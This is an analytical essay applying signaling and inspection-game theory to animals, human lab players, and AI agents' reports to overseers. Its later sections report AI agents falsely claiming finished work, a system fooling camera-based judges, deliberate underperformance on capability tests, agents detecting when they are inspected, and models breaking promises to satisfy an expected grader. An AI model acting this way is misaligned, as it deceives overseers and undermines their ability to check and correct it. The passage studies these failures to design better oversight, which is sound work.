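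Kane and Zollman argue that if partial honesty evolves more easily than full honesty, we should expect signals to have low costs. In begging, low costs are weak evidence of partial honesty, since they are also compatible with full honesty. A well-fed chick is kept honest by the cost it would bear if it begged like a hungry one. Researchers who measure only the normal begging of hungry chicks miss this cost. They would have to get well-fed chicks to beg just as hard and measure the effect on survival as well as energy use. To identify a hybrid equilibrium, they would also have to find well-fed chicks that beg and parents that refuse some begging chicks.

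Experimenters have more control when they set the payoffs. In *Why not lie?*, Polnaszek and Stephens had pairs of blue jays play a signaling game and concluded that costly signals enforce honesty. This is more direct evidence about cost than a field correlation, though it concerns learning by individual birds rather than evolution in a population. An experiment can separate the cost that honest senders bear from the cost that deters liars only by varying the two independently.

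### Partial honesty among human players

Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, tested the hybrid-equilibrium prediction on people. The cost of signaling in their game was too low to align the interests of sender and receiver, so full honesty was not an equilibrium. Participants still learned to signal in a partly informative way. An earlier version, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015), in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, presents this result as evidence that communication does not need the cooperation between speaker and listener that the philosopher Paul Grice described.

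Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, point out that the control condition in this design was a game in which the players' interests agreed and full communication was possible. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the honesty came from costs themselves or from the trade-offs that different senders face. They ran their own experiment to separate the two.

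The experiment involved 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest, in groups of 12, 16 or 20. Each group played three of nine versions of a game, for 20 rounds each. In each round, half of the players were senders, and half of the senders were of high quality. A sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to give the sender a resource. A sender of either quality earned 1,200 forints, then between four and five US dollars, for getting the resource. The receiver earned the same amount for giving to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. After each round, everyone learned the sender's quality, and the computer then assigned new roles and qualities. Participants received a fixed fee plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

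In some versions, the two symbols cost the same. In others, one symbol, the "high" signal, cost every sender 1,500 forints more than the other, a difference greater than the value of the resource. In the rest, it cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more. Theory predicts honesty only in this last group. Within each group, the researchers also varied whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints for the high signal, paid nothing or received 100.

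| Extra cost of the high signal | Signals that matched the sender's type | Decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for all senders | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

Honesty thus depended on the difference in trade-offs. It hardly varied with what honest senders paid. The rate was 60% when they paid to signal, 57% when the signal was free and 59% when they received money for sending it. These payments spanned a range of only 200 forints, so the experiment might have missed an effect of larger costs. But it contradicts the strong form of the handicap principle, because signals became informative even when honest senders profited from sending them.

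Even with the right trade-offs, honesty was far from complete. In the last rounds, about 65% of high-quality senders used the high signal, and more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided it. High-quality senders therefore erred more often than low-quality ones. This differs from the partial honesty of a hybrid equilibrium, where every high-quality sender would use the high signal and some low-quality senders would lie.

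Given the payoffs, these were mistakes. Receivers gave the resource after 80% of high signals and 36% of low ones, so the high signal raised a sender's average winnings by about 529 forints. It cost high-quality senders an extra 200, so those who did not use it gave up about 329 forints a round. A low-quality sender would have paid 1,500 for the same gain. Twenty rounds may have been too few for everyone to learn the code.

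Such mistakes also affect how to interpret Rubin and colleagues' result. If people are only partly honest even when full honesty is an equilibrium, partly informative signals alone do not show that a group has reached a hybrid equilibrium. The evidence would be stronger if liars and honest low-quality senders earned the same, or if the rates of lying and belief shifted as the formulas predict. Számadó and colleagues' experiment cannot provide this evidence, because a hybrid equilibrium needs lies to cost something but less than the liar could gain. In all nine versions, a lie cost either nothing or more than that gain.

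The versions with equal costs produced a weaker result. Overall, signals were unrelated to quality, but the researchers suspected that different groups had settled on opposite codes, as in Lewis's game. They relabeled the symbols so that "high" meant whichever one a group's high-quality senders had used more often, and then found that high-quality and low-quality senders used the high symbol at different rates. This test is nearly circular for senders, because relabeling would produce some difference even if everyone chose at random. The receivers' behavior is better evidence. They favored the relabeled high symbol more as the rounds went on, but their decisions were still no more accurate than chance.

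### Revealing more than self-interest predicts

Economists have tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory since the 1990s. A typical experiment replaces the line of states with a few numbers and varies how far the sender's preferred act is from the receiver's. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) reviews this work and adds a test in which participants write messages in their own words. In both kinds of experiment, senders exaggerate, but their messages still carry more information than the model allows, which economists call overcommunication.

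The two patterns are compatible because a receiver who expects some exaggeration can subtract it, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), that model explained behavior better than the alternatives they considered. Senders could send free messages, give up money to make a message more credible, or do both. They preferred free messages. Cheap talk tended to break down only when the interests of sender and receiver diverged further, and senders in high states then began to burn money. This fits the idea that people turn to costly signals mainly when cheaper communication fails, although these senders had both options from the start and did not need to evolve either one.

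A dislike of lying is only one possible cause of overcommunication. Lafky, Lai and Lim designed an experiment to separate it from concern for the other player's earnings and from differences in how far ahead people reason. Limited reasoning could have the same effect even when the bias is 1/4, where the standard model predicts that no information survives. A sender who expects receivers to take reports literally adds 0.25 to the true state, reporting 0.40 as 0.65. A receiver who reasons one step further subtracts 0.25 and recovers the truth. A sender who anticipates that correction adds 0.50, so the reports for about half of all states bunch together near the top of the scale. Each further step destroys more information, but people who stop after one or two steps still communicate a good deal.

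How long honesty would last depends on why senders overcommunicate. If the cause is limited reasoning, overcommunication should fade as senders gain experience. A dislike of lying could persist with practice, but it should depend on messages having an accepted meaning, so it does little to prevent deception when the signals are arbitrary symbols. When the high signal cost everyone 1,500 forints in Budapest, high-quality senders used it more than low-quality senders did, although it raised their average winnings by only about 331 forints. A dislike of lying might explain why some of them overpaid, but confusion about the payoffs is at least as likely because the symbols had no prior meaning.

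### What laboratory games cannot show about evolution

Participants in these experiments change their behavior by learning within an hour or two, often with explicit instructions about the payoffs. The results show which incentives people respond to, but not that mutation and selection would produce the same behavior in a population, or how receivers first come to respond to a signal. Participants also already have a language and habits of honesty, which an evolving population would have to acquire.

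The way an experiment assigns types can also affect its results. The Budapest players were sometimes high-quality and sometimes low-quality, so each could learn what both kinds of sender gain from each signal. A low-quality male bird usually stays low-quality for life. *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (2019) compared fixed types with types redrawn each period. According to learning theory, some senders with fixed types can keep making a choice that is not part of any Nash equilibrium, because they never see the evidence that would correct them. Redrawing types each period should prevent this, and the results supported the prediction. Players in a laboratory game with changing types may therefore correct mistakes that would last much longer in nature.

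Learning can also hide cycles. In Wagner's models, individuals who choose the best response to current behavior settle near a hybrid equilibrium, while those who imitate successful individuals keep circling it. If students reason about what others will do, a steady rate of lying in the laboratory is weak evidence of whether the rate in an animal population would be steady. A 20-round session is also short for detecting a slow cycle.

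## Whether the models apply to AI systems reporting to overseers

When an AI agent finishes a programming task and reports "done", it is in the sender's position. It has a record of whether the work succeeded. Its overseer, the person or program that reads the report, lacks that record and has to decide whether to accept the work or check it. The case for applying signaling theory here has four premises and a conclusion:

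1. Training strengthens ways of reporting that earn reward.
2. The reward depends on what the overseer does with the report.
3. In some states, a false report earns more than a true one.
4. The overseer adjusts its trust to experience.
5. Reporting that is honest only part of the time can therefore be stable.

### An inspection game

An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument's prediction. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and always reports those as done. When it fails a task, it can admit the failure or report "done" anyway. The overseer's payoff from accepting work is 1 if the work is good and −3 if it is flawed. The payoff from inspecting is 0 either way, because the effort cancels the gain from good work but inspection prevents the loss from flawed work. The agent gets 1 if the overseer accepts a false "done", −4 if an inspection exposes it, and 0 if the agent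 admits failure.

Economists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey, traces the subject from arms control problems in the 1960s to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Full honesty does not last if the overseer adapts. When every "done" is true, the overseer does best to accept them all, and a false one then earns the agent 1. If the agent instead reports every flawed task as done, accepting a report loses the overseer 0.6 on average, so it does best to inspect everything. Let q be the share of flawed tasks that the agent reports as done, and p the share of "done" reports that the overseer inspects. Each side is indifferent when

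0.6 × 1 − 0.4q × 3 = 0, so q = 1/2

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 0, so p = 1/5

Out of 100 tasks, the overseer receives 60 true "done" reports, 20 false ones and 20 admissions of failure. It inspects 16 of the 80 "done" reports and catches 4 false ones. It accepts the other 16 false reports, which lowers its payoff by 48 and cancels the 48 it gains from accepting good work. This is a hybrid equilibrium. As in the mating game, a heavier penalty would change how often the overseer believes a "done" report but not how often the AI system lies.

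*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes nearly the same game between two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to have an answer checked. With the payoffs above, its formulas also imply that three quarters of "done" reports are true and a fifth are checked.

### One network in place of a population

Evolutionary models may be relevant to a single network in training, even though it has no rivals, unlike a strategy in a population. The learners with urns had no rivals either, and Huttegger and colleagues explain that as balls accumulate in the urns, this kind of learning approximates a version of the replicator dynamics.

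Reinforcement learning in AI resembles the urns. Software scores the network's outputs and adjusts its internal numbers so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. Let x be the probability that the agent reports a flawed task as done, and Δ the extra reward this earns compared with admitting failure. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number determines x, and each training step moves that number in the direction that raises average reward. The two processes are then:

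replicator dynamics: dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ

gradient learning: dx/dt = [x(1 − x)]²Δ

Natural selection and training both increase lying when it brings an advantage and reduce it otherwise, and neither requires the agent to want anything. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an incentive toward a behavior only if the training signal makes that behavior more likely. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly treats an AI system's defection as a disposition that comes from how people built and trained it, not an intention.

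The comparison with evolution holds only while training continues. A deployed network with fixed weights no longer changes in response to reward, so the overseer's reactions shape its successors rather than the network itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of an AI system's "preferences": the rewards themselves, or a shorthand for choices coherent enough for a utility function to describe. The evolutionary argument needs only the rewards. Predicting how a finished network will respond to a new inspection policy requires the second meaning, and so requires assuming that the network's choices are coherent.

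### Habits of honesty

Language models start reinforcement learning with habits from human text and earlier training. A network also uses the same parameters to produce all its reports, so honesty that is rewarded on tasks that are easy to check may carry over to tasks that are hard to check. A firefly's flash has no comparable source of honesty. Language models can reveal more than their stated payoffs favor. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing Crawford and Sobel's game mostly announced the true state plus their own bias, which reveals the state.

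Such habits could matter a great deal, because the gradient learner changes very slowly when a behavior is rare. The following times are calculated from the two equations with Δ fixed at 1, as if the overseer believed every report:

| Lying at the start | Time to reach 50%, replicator dynamics | Time to reach 50%, gradient learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

When lying starts out very rare, it takes three times as long to spread in the population but about 76 times as long in the learner. An agent that starts out mostly honest could therefore stay that way throughout training, even though lying would earn more reward. If it never produces a false report in training, reward cannot reinforce lying at all. But the size of the delay depends on the training method, and methods that rescale rewards can give more weight to rare successes.

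Generalization can also spread dishonesty. If a network is rewarded for false reports on one kind of task, it may also make them on others, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. The objection therefore weakens predictions of how much an agent will lie more than it weakens the claim that reward affects lying. An equilibrium calculation leaves out where training started and how long it lasted, and these may determine the outcome for a network.

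### Words that people already trust

In Lewis's game, signals acquire meaning through use, but an AI agent reports in a language its overseer already speaks. Overseers respond to "done" from the first day, so honest reporting does not need the favorable starting conditions that it often needs in a population. For the same reason, overseers also believe the first false report.

A word's established meaning does not determine how reliably it is used. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts who rate companies their employers do business with. These analysts publish inflated recommendations, although they also gain from a reputation for accuracy. Readers who know this can subtract the inflation, but only when the reports are on a scale. In the inspection game, an overseer can learn that "done" is true three quarters of the time, but cannot tell from this which reports are false.

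The agent can also attach evidence, such as a log of passing tests. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* rates such verifiable disclosure as more trustworthy than cheap talk. If the agent cannot forge the log and could always produce one for good work, the overseer can infer failure from a report without one. The paper also warns that an AI system can dilute costly signals with ones that take little effort, such as a semblance of competence. A long, careful explanation from a person is some evidence of effort, but a language model can produce one as easily for a failed task as for a successful one.

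### Overseers who set the payoffs

AI developers choose how reports are rewarded, whereas peahens have no control over how hard it is for a peacock to grow his tail. When a program can test every result, developers can reward true reports directly instead of rewarding whatever the overseer accepts, so a false claim to have finished a task gets no reward.

In other tasks, the reward can depend only on what someone finds out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case where people watching a screen judged whether a robotic claw was handling an object, and the system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to succeed. Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer who can choose rewards freely can often get very good behavior from agents whose preferences are unknown, but their framework lets the reward depend on the true state as well as on the agent's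 report and action. An overseer who must spend resources to learn the state cannot use such rewards on every task.

Developers could instead reward admissions of failure. If an agent received 0.5 instead of 0 for an admission, a false "done" would have a lower expected reward than admitting failure once the overseer inspected more than 10% of "done" reports, half the earlier rate. At a reward of 1, no inspection would be necessary. But an agent that receives as much for admitting failure as for finishing has no reason to finish. Much lower rewards can cause the same problem. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver a reward of 0.1 for declining to answer, it came to decline almost every task.

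The overseer may also know how often tasks succeed. If it expects 60% and sees "done" on 80%, it can infer that a quarter of these reports are false. If it capped "done" reports at 60%, each false report would displace a true one, so the agent would gain nothing by lying if true reports brought the same reward. But reports can match a known total and still be false. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a decision maker knows that 40% of patients need a treatment, and an AI system sees an attribute that perfectly separates these patients from the other 60%. If the system is hostile, it can claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. The claim fits the known total, so the decision maker treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it. An agent rewarded only for accepted work has less reason to swap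 true reports for false ones than a system that aims to do harm.

### Overseers who can examine the sender

Developers can also read an agent's working notes, run it many times on the same task, or test it on tasks with known answers. No animal receiver can do anything similar. In the inspection game, these methods make inspection easier or more accurate, but inspection deters lying only if it is accurate enough. If an inspection exposes a false report with probability d, the agent benefits from lying unless the overseer inspects more than a fraction 1/(5d) of "done" reports. With d at 50%, that is 40% of reports. If d is below 20%, even inspecting every report does not deter lying. *AI Finds A Way* points out that people may lose the ability to judge a model's work as its expertise passes theirs, which would lower d on the tasks where they most depend on its reports.

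A further weakness of tests is that a capable agent can fail on purpose, although an incapable one cannot choose to pass. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who tests an AI system and then decides which actions to allow it. The payoffs are Crawford and Sobel's, but the designer does not know the system's bias. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can do as well as if it could observe both capability and bias, because capable systems gain freedom by showing their ability. If more capable systems are more biased, they would lose freedom by showing their ability, so they do better to hide it. The designer can then do no better than to ignore the test and give every system the same permissions.

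### Whether the mixture would be stable

An overseer can adjust its trust to experience only if it finds out when it was wrong. In the inspection game, it can learn this from its own inspections. It does better to inspect more if over a quarter of the inspected "done" reports are false, and less if under a quarter are. An overseer that never discovers the flawed work it accepts has no reason to lose trust. Training would then favor lying about every failure, and the overseer would lose 60 per 100 tasks, compared with 0 at the mixture.

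Even a well-informed overseer may not reach the mixture. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mixture does not in general attract learners that adjust in small steps, and that learning in such games can cycle. In one of their training runs, an auditor rewarded under a fixed scheme almost stopped checking as the solver improved. Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as behavior changes, to keep the pair near a state where the solver is honest and audits are rare, though this state is not an equilibrium. Random variation in an agent's reports might dampen the cycles, as mutation does in populations, but this depends on the training method.

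People in inspection experiments do not follow the formulas exactly either. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as predicted, but also deterred offenders more than the mixed equilibrium allows. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that partial honesty can be stable, but not to predict that an agent will lie about exactly half of its failures.

### Why commitment matters

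So far the overseer has chosen its inspection rate in response to the agent's behavior. Suppose instead that it commits to inspecting 21% of "done" reports, chosen at random, whatever it finds. A false "done" then earns the agent 0.79 − 0.84, or −0.05, so admitting failure is better. For every 100 tasks:

| | Overseer adapts | Overseer commits to 21% |
|---|---|---|
| False "done" reports | 20 | 0 |
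| Inspections | 16 | 12.6 |
| Flawed tasks accepted | 16 | 0 |
| Overseer's payoff | 0 | 47.4 |

The inspection rate is barely higher, and the number of inspections is lower because the agent sends fewer "done" reports. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) credits this result to Michael Maschler's 1966 work and extends it to repeated violations. The overseer gains because the agent is nearly indifferent at a rate of one fifth, so a tiny increase changes its behavior completely. An overseer that adapts cannot keep this gain, because it does better to inspect less as soon as lying declines, and the agent then does better to lie again.

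The commitment is hard to keep because, once the agent is honest, every inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and finds nothing wrong. Inspections then look wasteful, but the agent would start lying again if they stopped. von Stengel imagines an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or another random device with a verifiable probability. A company can automate the draw so that no one decides case by case whether a check is worthwhile, but managers can still lower the rate. Announcing a rate is also not enough for an agent in training, because reward changes its behavior only through the inspections that actually happen.

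An organization may instead hire a separate inspector and pay them for each lie they find. Agarwal and colleagues describe economic research in which such delegation restores commitment but creates a risk of collusion. An inspector may also become careless when there is nothing to find. The economist David Rahman proposed planting occasional violations to see whether the inspector reports them.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Neoh et al., 2026) recommends treating AI oversight as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. This approach suits overseers who have too few inspections to cover every target and must spread them unpredictably.

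If the overseer can commit to an inspection rate, a heavier penalty does reduce the number of inspections needed. When the penalty for a detected lie is 9 instead of 4, inspecting slightly more than a tenth of reports is enough, and when it is 99, the threshold is a hundredth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar pattern when someone who pays for AI work can commit to random inspections and choose the payments freely. The payer can always save more money by inspecting less often and paying more for inspected results, so there is no best policy.

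These models leave out the practical difficulty of learning the average reward for lying from experience. That average is zero at inspection rates of both a fifth and a hundredth, but the reward varies five times as much at the lower rate, where penalties are larger. An agent would therefore need about 25 times as many false reports to estimate the average equally well. It could go through a long stretch of training in which lying always seemed worthwhile.

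### When the sender can tell whether anyone is checking

Random inspection deters lying only if the agent cannot tell which reports the overseer will inspect. Suppose it picks up a cue, perhaps from the wording of a task, that correctly predicts 60% of the time whether the overseer will inspect. With a 21% inspection rate, the chance of inspection is only 15% when the cue suggests there will be none. That is below the 20% needed to deter lying, so the agent lies in those cases, which cover 56% of its failures. The overseer then loses 9.5 per 100 tasks, and would do better to inspect every report.

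A higher inspection rate can compensate for the cue, but the rate needed to deter lying rises quickly with the cue's accuracy:

| Accuracy of the cue | Inspection rate needed | Overseer's payoff per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 20% | 48 |
| 60% | 27% | 44 |
| 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 69% | 18 |

An agent that can count inspections poses a related problem. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the other party sees each one. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, with the same gain of 1 and penalty of 4. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first, second or third period with probabilities 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. The other party complies until the inspection and then violates in every remaining period, for an average of 0.43 violations. If the other party could not see whether the inspection had happened,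 the inspector could choose the period at random, giving each a one-third chance of inspection, and no violation would be worthwhile.

Hiding the schedule is therefore as important as setting the rate. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a more reliable judge every answer that the auditor flags, along with a random share of the others. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model sees it. The auditor then cannot reliably hide errors by staying silent, though the penalties still have to be large enough.

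Developers can also mix tests with real tasks. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the AI system cannot tell the two apart and has imperfect memory of earlier tasks. With enough tests, the developer does as well as it would with an aligned system. A misaligned system either gives itself away or behaves well to avoid detection. Good behavior meant to avoid detection lasts only as long as the system cannot tell tests from real tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the system would act if it could.

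### Several reporters

If a second agent reports independently of the first, the overseer may not need to commit to random inspections. Suppose both agents know whether a task succeeded, and the overseer inspects only when their reports disagree. Each agent gets a payoff of 1 if a false "done" is accepted and −4 if an inspection exposes its own false report. When a task fails, an agent gains from lying only if the other lies more than 80% of the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium without random inspections, which a single agent would need to stay honest.

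But both agents lying is also an equilibrium if the overseer accepts reports that agree. Two copies of one network with the same training are likely to lie about the same tasks, and when they do, their agreement adds no information. Randomly inspecting more than a fifth of agreed reports would make joint lying unprofitable, and the overseer could inspect fewer once both agents were honest. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) accounts for the risk of a bad equilibrium by having the auditor commit to a policy first and then judging that policy by the worst equilibrium it allows, which may not be truthful.

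Competition gives agents a reason to expose each other. *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing* models two agents who compete for a prize, after which a controller asks the loser whether the winner cheated. At equilibrium, only a loser who also cheated accuses the winner, presumably because losing despite cheating suggests that the winner cheated too. The controller tests the winner only after an accusation. Asking the loser reduces both cheating and the number of tests the controller needs.

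Several biased advisers can also be more useful than any one of them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults medical AI systems, each of which favors one company's drugs. If the biases cancel out in some weighted average of the systems' goals, competition among them can serve the doctor about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. This result requires the developers to commit to how their systems will converse and the doctor to know those rules, so it does not cover ordinary cheap talk. The biases do not cancel when every agent is rewarded for having its work accepted, because all of them then gain by overstating success.

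Bergemann and colleagues go further by rewarding each agent for how well its reports predict what the others are like. If the agents have sufficiently different beliefs about one another, and rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit, the designer can produce any outcome. They offer this as a theoretical benchmark. It fits copies of the same network poorly, because their beliefs may not differ enough for the scoring to tell them apart. Adding critics can also reduce how much checking gets done. Agarwal and colleagues note that when several critics review the same answer, each may leave the work to the others.

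## How training incentives affect the honesty of AI reports

AI coding agents leave logs of the files they open and the commands they run, so researchers can compare an agent's report with what it did. Field biologists can rarely check a signal so exactly. The logs show that current agents often misreport their work, but it is harder to establish whether training rewarded them for doing so.

### How often agents misreport their work

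In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review folders of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. The agent is the sender, the state is whether it opened every file, and the receiver is the user who reads its final report. No reward depends on the report during the test, so any incentive to misreport must come from earlier training.

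The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each of five tasks, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, which left 1,140 runs. Every model could hold all of a task's files in memory at once. The standard for opening a file was also lenient, since seeing one line found nowhere else was enough. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their reports on these incomplete reviews were as follows:

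| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The 213 silent reports withhold information without making an explicit false claim. But agents had instructions to explain how they had scoped the review, so a reader could easily take silence to mean that nothing was missing. Models differed in whether they stayed silent or made false claims. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in 10% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned coverage but falsely claimed it was complete in 59%.

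A claim of completeness would still give some information to a reader who knew these rates. If agents claimed completeness in all 366 runs where it was true, 47% of such claims would be true, whereas 32% of all reviews were complete. Knowing whether an agent had made the claim would provide 0.23 bits of information, out of a possible 0.91. A reader who believed the claim would be wrong more often than right, and would also miss real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

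These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues report that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled 435 reports from developers' recorded sessions with coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or fail to support it, so some of these claims may happen to be true.

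Most individual claims were accurate. Yang and colleagues built software to detect unfaithful claims. Its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims they scored were unfaithful. Because a long report contains many claims, more than a third of reports can still contain at least one unfaithful claim.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks, and gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These numbers are not estimates of misreporting, because an agent may cheat and admit it, or follow every rule and then overstate the result. Smyth and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and the rates they found may not hold for these newer models.

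### Mistakes and incentives

In a signaling game the sender knows the state, but some of the false reports that Yang and colleagues collected came from agents that didn't. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. Both agents had real evidence, but it didn't support their claims. Both seem to have been mistaken about the state, and a mistaken agent would send the same report even if it had every reason to be honest.

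Mistakes, however, should understate the work as well as overstate it, and the ones on record mostly overstate it. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. An incentive to look successful would produce this pattern, but so would the way the sample was collected, because users have much more reason to challenge a false "Done" than a report that undersells good work. The benchmark of Smyth and colleagues avoids that bias, but it puts all complete reviews in one category regardless of what the agent wrote about them, so it doesn't show how often agents describe a complete review as partial.

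How much the reporting agent knows also matters. Some agents delegate parts of a job to subagents, other AI agents that do the work and report back. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required delegation in some runs and prohibited it in others. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. An agent that delegates is a receiver as well as a sender, and it may pass on a false report that it had no reason to doubt. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

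By analogy with signaling games, training could produce false claims in two ways. In the first, the person or program scoring an agent's work can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, as in an inspection game with too little inspection. A report that admits a gap then scores lower than one that hides it, so training reinforces hiding gaps.

In the second case, the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports. Training then doesn't distinguish doing the work from announcing it, so the agent may learn to announce completion whether or not it has done the work. This becomes visible only later, when the agent gets a task too long or tedious to finish. Because training never rewarded a false report, these misleading reports are not deceptive in the sense of persisting because they benefit the sender, and the theory of conflicting interests doesn't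 explain them.

The two explanations call for different remedies. In the first case, better scoring would remove the reward for false reports. In the second, the scores were already right, so developers would instead have to add tasks that the agent fails. OpenAI has tried something close to this. According to Smyth and colleagues, it attributed false claims by its o3 model to scoring that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, since there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it for comparison. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

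### Changing what a model expects to be rewarded

An experiment by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research comes closer to showing a causal effect of incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. It tested whether the model's behavior depends on what the model expects the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, to reward.

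They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. In the other, the preferences were the other way round. Each version then faced a task in which it had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke the promise:

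| | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Here the model is the sender and the supervisor is the receiver. The signal is a promise about what the model will do, not a report on what it has done, so the result bears only indirectly on false work reports. The two versions of the test differed only in expected reward, and no actual reward was at stake.

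A model that followed its company's leaders would have kept its promise more often in the first column, where the leaders want honesty. The late copy kept it less often there, so its behavior tracked the grader. The gap between the columns grew from 16 points to 78 over the training run. This gap is more informative than either column alone, because both sets of documents made the early copy break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty had this effect, regardless of what the documents said about rewards.

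Similar tests on trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, checked whether the late copy was simply more influenced by any document. Over the course of training, the model increasingly chose the style the grader supposedly preferred, while its response to other authorities changed comparatively little.

This result gives some evidence about how a finished model would respond to a new inspection policy, which the analogy with evolution can't predict. The late copy changed its behavior after learning about a grader, without receiving any reward for breaking or keeping promises. If released models do the same, an overseer's policy could influence their reports as soon as they learn of it, and a mistaken belief about the policy could too. The 9% in the last cell is therefore poor evidence that the model is habitually honest, because the same model broke its promise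 87% of the time when it expected the opposite reward. However, developers give released models safety training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of this sensitivity would remain afterward.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the reward itself. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. In the sales task, the state is the product's true description, which the pitch-writing model sees. The receivers are 20 customers, simulated by another language model, who choose between two pitches. The pitch-writing model then trains on the pitch that most customers preferred. A second method also trains it to predict the customers' comments.

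After training, a third language model compared each text with its source and counted misstatements. These are the percentages of texts that contained them:

| | Before training | Trained on winning texts | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama, sales | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Llama, elections | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen, social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
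| Llama, social media | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

El and Zou emphasize relative changes. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, amounts in absolute terms to about three more misleading posts per hundred. Misstatements became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

If approval caused the increase in misstatements, they should rise where they win approval. The evidence on this is mixed. After training on winning texts, Qwen's sales pitches contained over 50% more misstatements but beat the untrained model's pitches only 50.08% of the time, which is no real gain. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. However, El and Zou report a strong correlation between approval and harmful content in eight of ten comparisons. A model trained on its own more vivid texts might also start to invent details, regardless of who chose the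 texts. A control group trained on randomly chosen texts would help separate the two explanations.

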